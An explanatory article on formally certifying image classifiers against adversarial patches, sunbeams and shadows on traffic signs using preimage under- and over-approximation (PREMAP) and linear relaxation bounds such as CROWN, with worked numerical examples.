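# Certifying neural networks against adversarial patch attacks through preimage approximation

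## Patch attacks, preimages and what a certificate says

An adversarial patch attack changes an image classifier's output by altering only one limited area of the picture, called the patch. The patch may hold a sticker, a smear of paint or a bright spot of light. Preimage approximation is a way of proving, for one trained neural network, one image and one patch position, that the classifier's answer stays the same for every patch content in a set, including contents that nobody has tried. A group centred on the University of Oxford developed the PREMAP family of algorithms for this purpose from 2023 onwards, and traffic signs are among the algorithms' main test cases.

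One of the best-known attacks also used traffic signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. To design the stickers, they collected pictures of signs at many distances and angles, then searched by computer for one printable pattern that would push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label across those conditions. They confined the pattern to a fixed mask on the sign's surface. Their classifier, trained on 17 common American signs, labelled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the lab test. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, it gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames, although it labelled a clean stop sign correctly in every frame. A second classifier, trained mostly on German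 signs, output "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary tests.

The attackers had the advantage of knowing the networks' internal weights and cropping each photograph by hand before classification. With a looser, partly random crop, the first classifier gave the intended wrong label for about 70% of images and the second for 60%. Counting any wrong label, they still misclassified 90% and 100% of images, respectively.

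An attacker can also use light to fool a recognition network without touching the sign. In *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) reproduced four attacks from earlier work: an invisible infrared spot, a laser line, sunlight reflected onto the sign in a chosen shape, and projected graffiti. They made 3,000 altered images for each attack and tested three recognition networks on them. The paper is mainly about a defence, a second neural network that repairs the image before classification, so it reports the damage indirectly. Repair brought average accuracy to 94.7%, which the paper describes as an improvement of 54.8%. Accuracy without repair was therefore about 40% if the improvement is in percentage points, or about 61% if it is relative. The three networks averaged about 96% on clean signs.

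A classifier that withstands all of these attacks may still be unsafe. In the same experiments, Cao and colleagues retrained the classifiers on one kind of light patch and tested them on all four kinds, and accuracy fell noticeably short of what image repair achieved. Training on all four kinds at once still left an average gap of 13.8%. The repair network has a related weakness. Cao and colleagues trained it on only four families of mask because, they concede, covering every possible pattern is impractical, and they measured the 94.7% against four known attack methods. That figure doesn't show whether an attacker who tuned a pattern against the repair network and the classifier together would do better.

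More testing cannot rule out every patch attack, because even a small patch has too many possible contents to try. A 3 × 3 pixel colour patch contains 27 numbers, and if each can take 256 levels, there are 256²⁷ possible contents, or roughly 10⁶⁵.

In this field, a certificate is a mathematical proof about the behaviour of a trained network, not approval by a regulator or testing body. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the aim with a black square drawn over part of a traffic sign. The proof should guarantee the prediction for every combination of colours that the square could contain. Such a proof covers even attacks that do not exist yet, provided they change only the part of the image inside the square. It also leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas many other defences retrain the network or add components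 around it.

### Images, scores and layers

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. The traffic-sign images in Björklund and colleagues' experiments are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network is a function f that turns this list, x, into a shorter list of scores, one for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. A widely used German traffic-sign collection has 43 classes, so for its images f(x) is a list of 43 scores.

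The network computes the scores in layers. Each layer takes the list a from the layer before it (the first layer takes the image) and forms weighted sums, z = Wa + b. The table W holds the weights, and the list b holds constants called biases. Training sets both, and they stay fixed during certification. Each entry of z is the incoming value of one neuron. Most layers then apply a simple non-linear function to every entry. In the networks considered here, this function is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without it, the layers would collapse into a single linear function, which would make proofs about the network easy but the network useless for most images.

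In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum over only a small window, and the layer reuses the same few weights at every window position across the image. Convolutional networks suit images well and need fewer weights, but they tend to have far more neurons. The fully connected network that Björklund and colleagues trained has three layers of 300 ReLU neurons, 900 in total. Their convolutional network has fewer weights, but its first layer alone has 30 × 30 × 32 = 28,800 ReLU neurons.

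### The preimage and its approximations

Suppose a patch covers part of a stop sign. The input region C is the set of all images under consideration: the original picture with every allowed content of the patch, all other pixels staying fixed. The output condition O is a set of linear inequalities on the scores. For "the network still answers stop" these state that the score for stop is at least as high as each of the other scores, which makes 42 inequalities when there are 43 classes. The preimage is then the set of inputs in the region whose outputs satisfy the condition:

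P = {x in C : f(x) satisfies O}.

An under-approximation is a set U contained in P, so every image in U is guaranteed to keep its class. An over-approximation is a set V that contains P, so every image in the input region but outside V is guaranteed to violate the condition. Together they give U ⊆ P ⊆ V. The two sets do not determine whether an image in V but outside U satisfies the condition. PREMAP builds each set from non-overlapping polytopes, which are bounded sets described by finitely many linear inequalities (a polygon in two dimensions, a polyhedron in three).

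*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy problem. A network receives the position (x₁, x₂) of a car in a 2-by-2 square car park and assigns the car to one of four parking lots, one in each quadrant. The output condition is "lot 1 has the highest score", and the true preimage is the lower left quadrant, where both coordinates run from 0 to 1. A first, unrefined run of the algorithm gives an under-approximation inside this quadrant, roughly a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (0.72, 0), (0.95, 0.94) and (0, 0.63), which fills about 64% of it. The first over-approximation is a larger polygon that extends past the quadrant's top and right-hand sides and has about 1.39 times its area.

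Four positions show how to read the drawing.

| Position | Where it lies | What the approximations prove |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | inside the under-approximation | the network assigns lot 1 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | in the true preimage, outside the under-approximation | nothing |
| (1.1, 0.5) | outside the true preimage, inside the over-approximation | nothing |
| (1.5, 1.5) | outside the over-approximation | the network does not assign lot 1 |

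The two middle rows are failures of precision, not errors. An approximation that is too cautious proves less than it could, but what it proves is still true. More computation can remove these failures.

### Which inputs, rather than whether all of them

Most work on verifying neural networks tries to decide whether every input in the region keeps its class or, in the notation above, whether P equals C. This is a natural question for patch attacks, since the attacker chooses the patch's content and needs only one that works. A yes settles the question, but from a no the user learns little more than that a harmful content exists. A network that fails on a tiny fraction of the patch's possible contents gets the same verdict as one that fails on half of them.

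The preimage question is which inputs in the region keep their class. It includes, as a special case, the question of whether all of them do. The answer is yes if an under-approximation fills the entire region, and no if an over-approximation leaves out any part of it. Otherwise, preimage approximation gives an explicit set of safe inputs and an estimate of how much of the region they occupy. That proportion describes the network, not the probability that an attack will fail, because an attacker does not choose the patch's contents at random.

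Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with α,β-CROWN, a yes-or-no verifier that had won the field's annual competition. One test used a network that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. For a narrow range of the pole's rotation speed, the verifier proved that the network always chooses the required push, and PREMAP's under-approximation covered the whole preimage. For a wider range, the verifier returned "no" after 6.9 seconds. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to produce two polytopes of inputs for which the required push is guaranteed, and these covered 94.9% of the preimage.

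A second test let every pixel of a handwritten digit vary by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took about 3 seconds to find two polytopes that covered an estimated 100% of the input region. Because PREMAP estimates coverage from random samples, it can miss a small gap, so this result does not verify the whole region. The guarantee for inputs inside the polytopes does not depend on sampling.

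### Why the exact preimage is out of reach

Having P itself would be better, and in principle a computer can find it. A ReLU neuron has two modes. It outputs zero when its input is negative, and otherwise passes the input on. Once every neuron's mode is fixed, the network is a single linear function, and the part of the preimage with that combination of modes is a polytope. An exact algorithm can go through the combinations and collect these polytopes.

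Computing the preimage exactly is impractical because there can be too many linear pieces. N neurons have up to 2ᴺ combinations of modes, which is about 10²⁷¹ for the 900 neurons of the fully connected traffic-sign network. Many combinations never occur, since all the neurons respond to the same inputs, but even a small patch can leave a very large number. A three-by-three colour patch has 27 free values, and the 300 neurons of the first layer alone can cut the space of patch contents into as many as 10³⁸ linear pieces. Even on the toy car park, with two inputs and 20 neurons, an existing exact method took about 53 minutes on average, compared with roughly one second for either of PREMAP's approximations.

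Even the yes-or-no question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time in the worst case. In practice, good verifiers and PREMAP both use linear bounds that are quick to compute, and they split the input region where those bounds are too loose.

### From the first algorithm to PREMAP2

This line of work began with *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023), which combined linear bounds with repeated splitting of the input region to build under-approximations. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska applied the algorithm to 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, to their knowledge the first attempt to compute preimages for an image task of that size. Their tests already included patches. The conference version appeared at TACAS (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2024), and PREMAP followed in the *Journal of Machine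 Learning Research* in 2025. PREMAP added a full treatment of over-approximations, a technique that carries the effect of each split on a neuron through the rest of the network, and a better rule for choosing which input value to split. The new rule roughly halved the computing time for the same precision.

PREMAP was limited in practice to fully connected networks of moderate size. PREMAP2, the algorithm of Björklund and colleagues, follows the same outline but computes tighter bounds, chooses the neurons to split more carefully and draws new samples as the regions shrink. These changes made convolutional networks tractable. PREMAP2 also gives confidence intervals for its volume estimates and lets the user weight some inputs more heavily than others.

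## Describing a patch or a beam of light as a set of images

PREMAP needs a trained network, an input region and an output condition. The network already exists, so describing an attack means specifying the input region and the output condition. The input region must be a box, which means each number in the image has a lower and an upper limit and can take any value between them, independently of the others.

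### A patch as limits on pixel values

Each of the 3,072 colour values in a traffic-sign image, x₁ to x₃₀₇₂, lies between 0 (none of that colour) and 1 (the full amount). For a patch, the limits are 0 and 1 for every value inside the covered area. Every value outside it is fixed, so both limits equal the value in the original photograph. The smallest patch that Björklund and colleagues tested, 3 × 3 pixels, has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 free values. The largest, 6 × 6 pixels, has 108, or 3.5% of the image's values.

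Percentages of such a region are percentages of its volume in the 27 or 108 free dimensions. Its volume in all 3,072 dimensions is zero, because most sides of the box have zero length.

The box is defined in the space of pixel values, so the covered area of the image can have any shape. The box also includes images with smaller patches inside that area, since covered pixels may keep their original values. A proof for every possible content of a 6 × 6 patch therefore also holds for a 3 × 3 patch in any of the 16 positions inside it.

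### "Still a stop sign" as inequalities

The condition "the sign is still read as stop" has one inequality for each of the 42 rival classes j:

f_stop(x) − f_j(x) ≥ 0.

Björklund and colleagues write each inequality in the general form c_j · f(x) + d_j ≥ 0, where c_j is a list of 43 constants. Here c_j has 1 in the position for stop, −1 in the position for the rival and 0 everywhere else, and d_j is 0. The 42 lists form the weights of an extra linear layer after the network's last layer. The extended network outputs 42 margins instead of 43 scores, and the condition holds exactly when no margin is negative. For example, if the scores for stop, yield and a speed limit are 5.1, 3.0 and 4.6, stop's margins over them are 2.1 and 0.5.

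The extra layer helps with the proof. Suppose that, as the patch changes, the score for stop varies between 4 and 7 and the score for yield between 3 and 6. These ranges overlap, so the ranges alone do not show which class scores higher. But the two scores may rise and fall together, with stop always at least 0.5 ahead. An algorithm that bounds the margin directly can prove this.

A negative d_j makes the condition stricter. With d_j = −0.5, stop must lead by at least 0.5, and any negative value rules out ties.

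The output condition can also describe a particular mistake. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, the attackers wanted the network to output "Speed Limit 45". If the condition is that this class has the highest score, any patch content outside an over-approximation of the preimage provably does not cause the mistake. The opposite condition, that the network does not output "Speed Limit 45", does not fit the required form, which is a list of inequalities that must all hold, because it is met when any one other class scores higher.

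### Sunbeams and shadows

A sunbeam can only add light, so Björklund and colleagues used a photograph of a stop sign as the lower limit of the input region. The upper limit was the same photograph with a white triangle of whole pixels drawn over part of it. Inside the triangle, each value can range from its value in the photograph, x_i, up to 1. PREMAP2 certified more of this region the longer it ran.

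A red pixel with colour values (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) can become only slightly redder, but its green and blue values can rise by almost the full range, which turns it pink or white. White lettering is already near the upper limit and hardly changes. Such a beam can hide the letters by brightening their background, but it cannot darken them.

A shadow is encoded like a beam of light, except that it lowers pixel values instead of raising them. If a shaded surface receives a fraction q of its former light, and pixel values are proportional to light, a value x_i becomes q·x_i. Since q can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the new value lies between 0 and x_i. The upper limit is therefore the original photograph, and the lower limit is the same photograph with the shaded area in black. Some light from the sky usually reaches a shaded sign, so a user may prefer to assume that at least a fraction k of the light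 remains, which raises the lower limit to k·x_i.

| Pixels | Lower limit | Upper limit | Range if the original value is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a patch | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Inside a sunbeam | x_i | 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Inside a shadow that leaves at least half the light | 0.5·x_i | x_i | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Outside the affected area | x_i | x_i | 0.8 only |

The sunbeam and shadow regions both lie inside the patch region for the same pixels, so a proof that a network is safe against every possible patch on those pixels also covers sunbeams and shadows. A network that fails on some patches may still be provably safe against a sunbeam or a shadow.

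Tighter limits make a proof easier but leave out some attacks. Björklund and colleagues discuss a dark photograph, in which an ordinary sticker would also look dark. A user could lower the upper limit to match, but the region would then exclude stickers with reflectors or lamps. The researchers kept the full range and instead gave more weight to realistic contents.

### What a result for the box says about real beams

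The sunbeam region is a box that contains far more images than real sunbeams produce. Sunlight brightens neighbouring pixels together, but the box also includes an image in which one pixel turns white, the next keeps its colour and a third gains only blue.

A simple model of a real beam has a single parameter, its strength s. If x is the photograph and u is the photograph with the white triangle, the images

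L(s) = x + s(u − x), with s between 0 and 1,

show the triangle fading in evenly. They form a straight line through the box, from the corner where every value is at its lower limit to the corner where every value is at its upper limit.

A proof that covers the whole box covers every image on this line. It also covers beams with soft edges, coloured beams and beams broken up by leaves, provided they only add light and stay within the triangle. The user does not need an accurate physical model of any of them. A failure is less informative, because a harmful image in the box may be a pattern that light cannot make.

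The percentage of the box that an under-approximation fills is a poor guide to how well it covers real beams. Perfectly even beams form a line, which has no volume, and beams that are only roughly even also take up almost none of the box. In a beam covering a 3 × 3 area, each of the 27 colour values moves some fraction of the way from its original level to 1. Beams whose 27 fractions all lie within 0.1 of one another take up only about 2 parts in 10²⁵ of the box's volume. An under-approximation that fills 90% of the box could therefore contain all the even beams or none of them.

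Substituting L(s) into the inequalities that describe the certified set's polytopes leaves inequalities in s alone, so each polytope contains either one interval of beam strengths or none. Together, these intervals give the strengths at which the network provably still outputs "stop".

### Lighting models with a few parameters

Another approach is to exclude the impossible patterns from the start. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) gave an early argument for this in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*. They compared a brightened handwritten digit with one covered in random noise. The two were similarly far from the original (17.16 and 16.02), but the brightened digit was clearly the same digit and the noisy one was harder to read. They proposed verifying networks against transformations such as brightening, rather than against every image within some distance.

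*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) expresses transformations such as brightness and contrast changes as extra layers placed before the network. For a brightness change e_b and a contrast change e_c, every pixel value x_i becomes (1 + e_c)x_i + e_b, cut off at 0 and 1. Two ReLUs compute the cutoff as ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which equals z between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. The photograph becomes part of the new layer's fixed weights, so the only inputs are e_b and e_c. Existing verification tools can handle the longer network because it uses the same kinds of operation as the original.

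Mohapatra and colleagues tested the idea on a fully connected traffic-sign network by changing the lightness of the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they gave each pixel its own independent range, the largest change they could certify averaged 0.005. Using one parameter for the whole image raised this to 0.134, and splitting the parameter's range into smaller pieces raised it to 0.332. A grid search found the network's first wrong answers at an average change of 0.365, so even a perfect method could certify only slightly larger changes.

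The independent version can do worse because its bounds may be too loose or because its larger region may really contain misclassified images. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) gives an example of the second, testing a network with 11.7 million parameters against blurring on 50 images that it classified correctly. In the independent version, each pixel could take any value between the darkest and brightest in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and the verifier found a misclassified image in all 50 regions. With a single parameter for the strength of a 3 × 3 blur, limited to a fifth of full strength, the verifier proved 46 of the 50 cases safe and found real failures in the other four. The independent version covers many more kinds of filtering than blur, so its failures do not show that the network is weak against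 blur.

The choice of encoding can also change which network looks safer. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared two networks on the same images. For one image, both networks withstood independent pixel changes of up to 0.002, but one withstood haze of strength 0.451 and the other only 0.225. For another image, the network that was weaker against independent pixel changes was stronger against haze.

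Fewer inputs do not guarantee a better proof, however. The simplest way to bound a network is to carry a separate range for each neuron from layer to layer. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) proved that this method gives exactly the same result for one shared brightness parameter as for independent pixel changes of the same size, because after the first layer it no longer tracks that all the pixels move together. Linear bounds, which PREMAP uses, can keep this information.

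Mohapatra and colleagues showed that if one pass of linear bounds certifies a set of images, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. This limits certification against rotation, because the average of two rotated copies of a sign looks like a double exposure and may belong to another class. On the traffic-sign network, a single pass certified an average rotation of only 0.04 degrees. Dividing the range of angles into many small steps raised this to 31.5 degrees. Brightness changes avoid the problem before pixel values are cut off at 0 and 1, because averaging two brightness levels gives another brightness level.

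### More realistic light

Bias fields can describe light that fades across a sign, which a single strength cannot, because they use a smooth polynomial to set how much each position brightens or darkens. Henriksen and Lomuscio describe a version with 16 coefficients for multiplying the original pixel values and 16 for adding to them, which gives 32 inputs instead of 3,072. Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues had earlier used the multiplying kind to analyse networks with up to 6.5 million ReLU neurons in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021). A smooth polynomial cannot reproduce the sharp edge of a sunbeam by itself, but a fixed mask could confine the field to a triangle.

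Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) used a similar one-parameter model in *veriFIRE* to verify an industrial system's network, which detects wildfires in aerial infrared images. They put a layer L(s) = b + s·t before the network, where b is a fixed background, t is a fixed pattern of heat and s is its intensity. They required that the network's confidence never fall below its starting value as the intensity rises to double. The verifier proved this in 1,134 of 2,011 cases and found a counterexample in the other 877, all within five minutes.

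Refaeli and colleagues then let four parameters vary: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, its intensity and the amount of blur. With a limit of four hours per case, the verifier proved 548 cases, refuted 212 and ran out of time on the remaining 1,251. They used a small neural network to approximate the manufacturer's blur formula, so the proofs apply to the approximation. The network's measured errors were below the sensor's noise level, but they had not yet verified the network.

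Other researchers learn the possible changes from data. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) replaces the pixels of driving images with a learned description that has about 600 times fewer inputs. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, examine the 500 most similar images in a collection and certify changes along the directions in which those images differ. Their guarantee is statistical and applies to a vote over many randomly altered copies of the image rather than to the original network's single answer. It is also aimed at natural variation, and does not cover an attacker's beam or sticker if it looks unlike anything in the collection.

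PREMAP could also use a few-parameter model, since adding a linear layer in front of a ReLU network produces another ReLU network. With L(s) in front, the preimage would be a set of beam strengths, and a result of 90% would mean 90% of the strengths between none and full. The problem would also be much smaller, because each of the 300 first-layer neurons would change mode at most once as s increases. This would give at most 301 linear pieces, compared with up to 10³⁸ for a 3 × 3 patch. But the proof would no longer cover uneven or coloured beams.

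### What stays fixed

Both the box and the one-parameter beam assume one fixed photograph and one fixed set of affected pixels. If the beam moves sideways and brightens even one pixel outside the triangle, the image leaves the input region and the proof no longer applies. The same happens if the camera reacts to the glare by darkening the rest of the picture, or if the car moves closer and the sign appears larger. A user can also let the surrounding pixels vary slightly, but each added pixel brings three more free values.

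Position is hard to include as another parameter because it changes in whole pixels. Mohapatra and colleagues tried every position and size of a square covering part of the image, which took an average of 0.14 seconds on their traffic-sign network. This was quick because the square's content was fixed, so they had only one image to check for each position and size. If the content can vary, each position requires a new preimage computation.

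## Bounding the network with linear functions

Each margin in the output condition is a function of the patch content, and it can have an enormous number of linear pieces. Linear relaxation encloses it between two functions that have only one piece each. If g_j(x) is the network's margin over rival class j, the method finds linear functions low_j and up_j such that

low_j(x) ≤ g_j(x) ≤ up_j(x)

for every image x in the input region. Wherever low_j(x) is at least 0, the true margin is too. One linear inequality describes that part of the region, and the computer never has to list the network's pieces.

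### The three cases of a ReLU

The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need replacing. Suppose one neuron's incoming value z stays between l and u for every image in the input region.

| Neuron | Range of z | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active | l ≥ 0 | z | z |
| Unstable | l < 0 < u | αz, with α from 0 to 1 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

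An inactive neuron always outputs 0 and an active one always outputs z, so replacing them with linear functions causes no error. The graph of an unstable neuron is flat up to 0 and then rises. The tightest straight line above it runs through its endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u). Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the graph, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

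The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at the bend, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 for an interval from −1 to 1 but only about 0.09 for an interval from −0.1 to 1, so a neuron that is almost stable adds little error to the bound.

The best lower line depends on where accuracy matters. With α = 0 it matches the ReLU for negative z but is too low by u at z = u, while with α = 1 it matches for positive z but is too low by |l| at z = l. The area between the line and the ReLU is (αl² + (1 − α)u²)/2, which is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and at α = 0 if it is smaller. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, chooses α by this rule. An earlier method kept the lower line parallel to the upper one. Choosing its slope separately let CROWN certify changes to an image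 that were up to 26% larger.

Minimizing the area at each neuron does not always give the tightest bound for the whole network, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) points out. PREMAP therefore leaves α adjustable.

Linear relaxation also works for other activation functions. For instance, any line αz with α between −1 and 1 is a valid lower bound for the absolute value |z|, according to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026). CROWN also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

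### Working backwards through the layers

CROWN combines these lines into a bound on the whole network by starting at the output and working back to the pixels. For a lower bound on one margin, the steps are:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last ReLU layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each output by one of its two lines. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line. If the coefficient is negative, use the upper line.
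3. The expression is now linear in that layer's incoming values. Substitute z = Wa + b, which writes them in terms of the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only pixel values remain.

The signs matter because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. If a neuron's output a is at most 0.7, then −2a is at least −1.4. For an upper bound on the margin, the choices in step 2 are reversed.

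For a network with three ReLU layers, the resulting lower bound is

low(x) = w D₃ W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x + constant.

Here w holds the margin's weights on the last ReLU layer, each W is a layer's table of weights, and each D is a table with the chosen slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Only step 2 introduces error. A convolution is also a weighted sum, so the method can substitute it exactly.

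Working backwards lets some errors cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the margin through one path and lowers it by the same amount through another, and the later neurons on both paths are active. The two coefficients add to zero before the method chooses a line to bound the neuron, so the neuron contributes no error. A method that passed ranges forwards would count the neuron's uncertainty twice.

The lines in step 2 require the limits l and u. For the first layer, these follow directly from the limits on the pixels. For example, if a neuron receives 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.1 and both pixels are between 0 and 1, then l is −0.1 (at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1) and u is 0.6 (at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0). For a neuron in a later layer, the method treats the incoming value as the network's output, works backwards to the pixels, and finds the smallest or largest value of the resulting linear function in the same way.

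Repeating this for every hidden neuron takes the most computing time. For a network with m layers of n neurons, CROWN's computing time grows in proportion to m²n³, which is still far slower than the exponential growth of exact methods. Zhang, Weng and colleagues bounded a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended the procedure from simple chains of layers to networks with branches and other kinds of operation. They proved that the bounds remain valid and published software that derives them automatically. They also described a variant that needs less computation. It carries plain ranges forward to get l and u for the hidden neurons and works backwards only from the output. They call this family of methods linear relaxation based perturbation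 analysis, or LiRPA. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes LiRPA as the basis of state-of-the-art neural network verification, and both PREMAP and PREMAP2 use it.

### From bounds to guaranteed sets

PREMAP computes one pair of bounds for each inequality in the output condition. For "still a stop sign" there are 42. The under-approximation consists of the images in the input region for which all 42 lower bounds are at least 0:

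U = {x in C : low_j(x) ≥ 0 for every j}.

For any image x in U and every rival j, g_j(x) ≥ low_j(x) ≥ 0. No margin is negative, so the network still classifies x as "stop". U therefore lies inside the preimage.

The over-approximation uses the upper bounds:

V = {x in C : up_j(x) ≥ 0 for every j}.

V contains the whole preimage. Any image x in the preimage lies in the input region and has no negative margins, so up_j(x) ≥ g_j(x) ≥ 0 for every rival j, and x belongs to V. A single negative upper bound therefore proves that the network no longer assigns an image its class.

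Both proofs apply only when x is in the input region C, because the limits l and u hold only there. PREMAP therefore includes the limits of C in the description of each polytope.

For a 3 × 3 colour patch, all pixels outside the patch are constants, so each bound has 27 coefficients and one constant. A first under-approximation therefore consists of 42 × 28 = 1,176 numbers, plus the limits 0 and 1 on each patch value. A user can check whether it covers a particular sticker by computing 42 weighted sums and looking at their signs, without running the network.

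### Two pixels by hand

A network with one ReLU is small enough to work through completely. Two patch pixels x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the margin over the only rival class is

g = 0.6 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The margin becomes negative and the class changes when x₁ + x₂ is above 1.6. The preimage is therefore the unit square without a triangle at the corner where both pixels are brightest. The triangle's two short sides are 0.4 long, so its area is 0.08 and the preimage has area 0.92.

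The neuron's incoming value z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so the neuron is unstable. Its upper line is (z + 1)/2, which equals (x₁ + x₂)/2. Since the ReLU has a negative coefficient in the margin, the lower bound uses this upper line:

low = 0.6 − (x₁ + x₂)/2.

The lower bound is at least 0 when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.2. This region is the under-approximation, and its area is 1 − 0.8²/2 = 0.68, about 74% of the preimage's area. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.7, the true margin is 0.2 but the lower bound is −0.1, so the method cannot certify this content although it is safe.

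The upper bound on the margin uses the neuron's lower line αz:

up = 0.6 − α(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

With α = 0, up is always 0.6, so the over-approximation is the whole square, 1.09 times the area of the preimage. With α = 1, the condition up ≥ 0 becomes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.6, which describes the preimage exactly.

| Approximation | Condition on x₁ + x₂ | Area | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-approximation | at most 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
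| Exact preimage | at most 1.6 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Over-approximation, α = 0.8 | at most 1.75 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Over-approximation, α = 0 | no limit | 1 | 1.09 |

A good slope for the lower line removes all the error from the over-approximation here, but it cannot improve the under-approximation, which does not use that line. Only splitting the region, which PREMAP does next, can reduce the under-approximation's error.

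### Adding a second layer

Relaxation errors build up from layer to layer. To see this, call the first neuron's output h and feed it into a second neuron, so that the margin becomes

g = ReLU(0.5 − h) − 0.2.

The predicted class now stays the same when h is at most 0.3, which means x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.3. This preimage has area 0.755.

Because h lies between 0 and 1, the second neuron's incoming value lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and this neuron is unstable too. Working backwards, its output has a positive coefficient, so the lower bound uses its lower line. With slope 1 this gives g ≥ 0.3 − h. Now h has a negative coefficient, so its upper line (x₁ + x₂)/2 takes its place and the bound becomes

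low = 0.3 − (x₁ + x₂)/2.

This certifies x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.6, an area of only 0.18. The certified share of the preimage falls from 74% with one unstable neuron to 24% with two in succession. No other slope for the second neuron certifies a larger area.

The example also shows that the best slope for a neuron depends on which bound the method is computing. Using slope 0 for the first neuron's lower line gives the limits −0.5 and 0.5 on the second neuron's incoming value. With slope 1, the method could prove only that this value is at most 1.5, which would raise the second neuron's upper line and enlarge the best over-approximation from x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.6 to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.73. But slope 1 is the right choice for the first neuron in the final step back to the pixels, because slope 0 would leave the whole square as the over-approximation.

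*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this effect by adjusting the slopes in all layers together. The usual alternative was to keep both extreme lower lines, 0 and z, for every unstable neuron and pass all the inequalities to a linear-programming solver. If l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same answer as the solver. But adjusting the slopes can also tighten l and u in later layers, which are constants in the linear program. In the paper's illustration, the adjusted bounds soon became tighter than the solver's original bound. Rerunning the solver with the tighter l and u gave a slightly better bound still. Adjusting the slopes can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving the linear program.

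### Choosing slopes for volume

A yes-or-no verifier tries to prove that the margin is not negative anywhere in the region, so the result depends on the worst point. Xu, Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the slopes that maximize the minimum of low(x) over the region. If this minimum is at least 0, the whole region is safe.

For a preimage, this can be the wrong goal. Take the same two pixels but a margin that is positive only when they are bright:

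g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.3.

The ReLU now has a positive coefficient, so the lower bound is α(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.3. It is lowest at the dark corner, where it equals −α − 0.3. The verifier's best choice is α = 0, which gives −0.3, the true minimum. But the bound is then −0.3 everywhere, so it does not certify any inputs. With α = 1, the lowest value drops to −1.3, but low ≥ 0 becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.3, which is the entire preimage.

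PREMAP chooses slopes that make the under-approximation as large as possible, or the over-approximation as small as possible. Computing a polytope's exact volume is slow, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it by drawing random images from the region and counting how many fall inside the polytope.

This count is a poor guide for adjusting α, because a small change in a slope usually moves no sample across the boundary. In the first two-pixel example, the over-approximation is the whole square for every α up to 0.6. All the samples stay inside, so the count doesn't show that a larger slope would help. Zhang and colleagues replace the count with a smooth formula that also depends on how far each sample is from the boundary.

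An image is inside the under-approximation when the smallest of its K lower bounds is at least 0. The formula replaces the smallest of the numbers y₁, …, y_K by

−log(e^(−y₁) + … + e^(−y_K)).

Log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, smoothly approximates the maximum, and the minus signs make it approximate the minimum instead. For lower bounds of 2.1 and 0.5, it gives 0.32, while the true minimum is 0.5. The smooth minimum is never above the true one and, for K inequalities, is at most log K below it, which is about 3.7 when K is 42.

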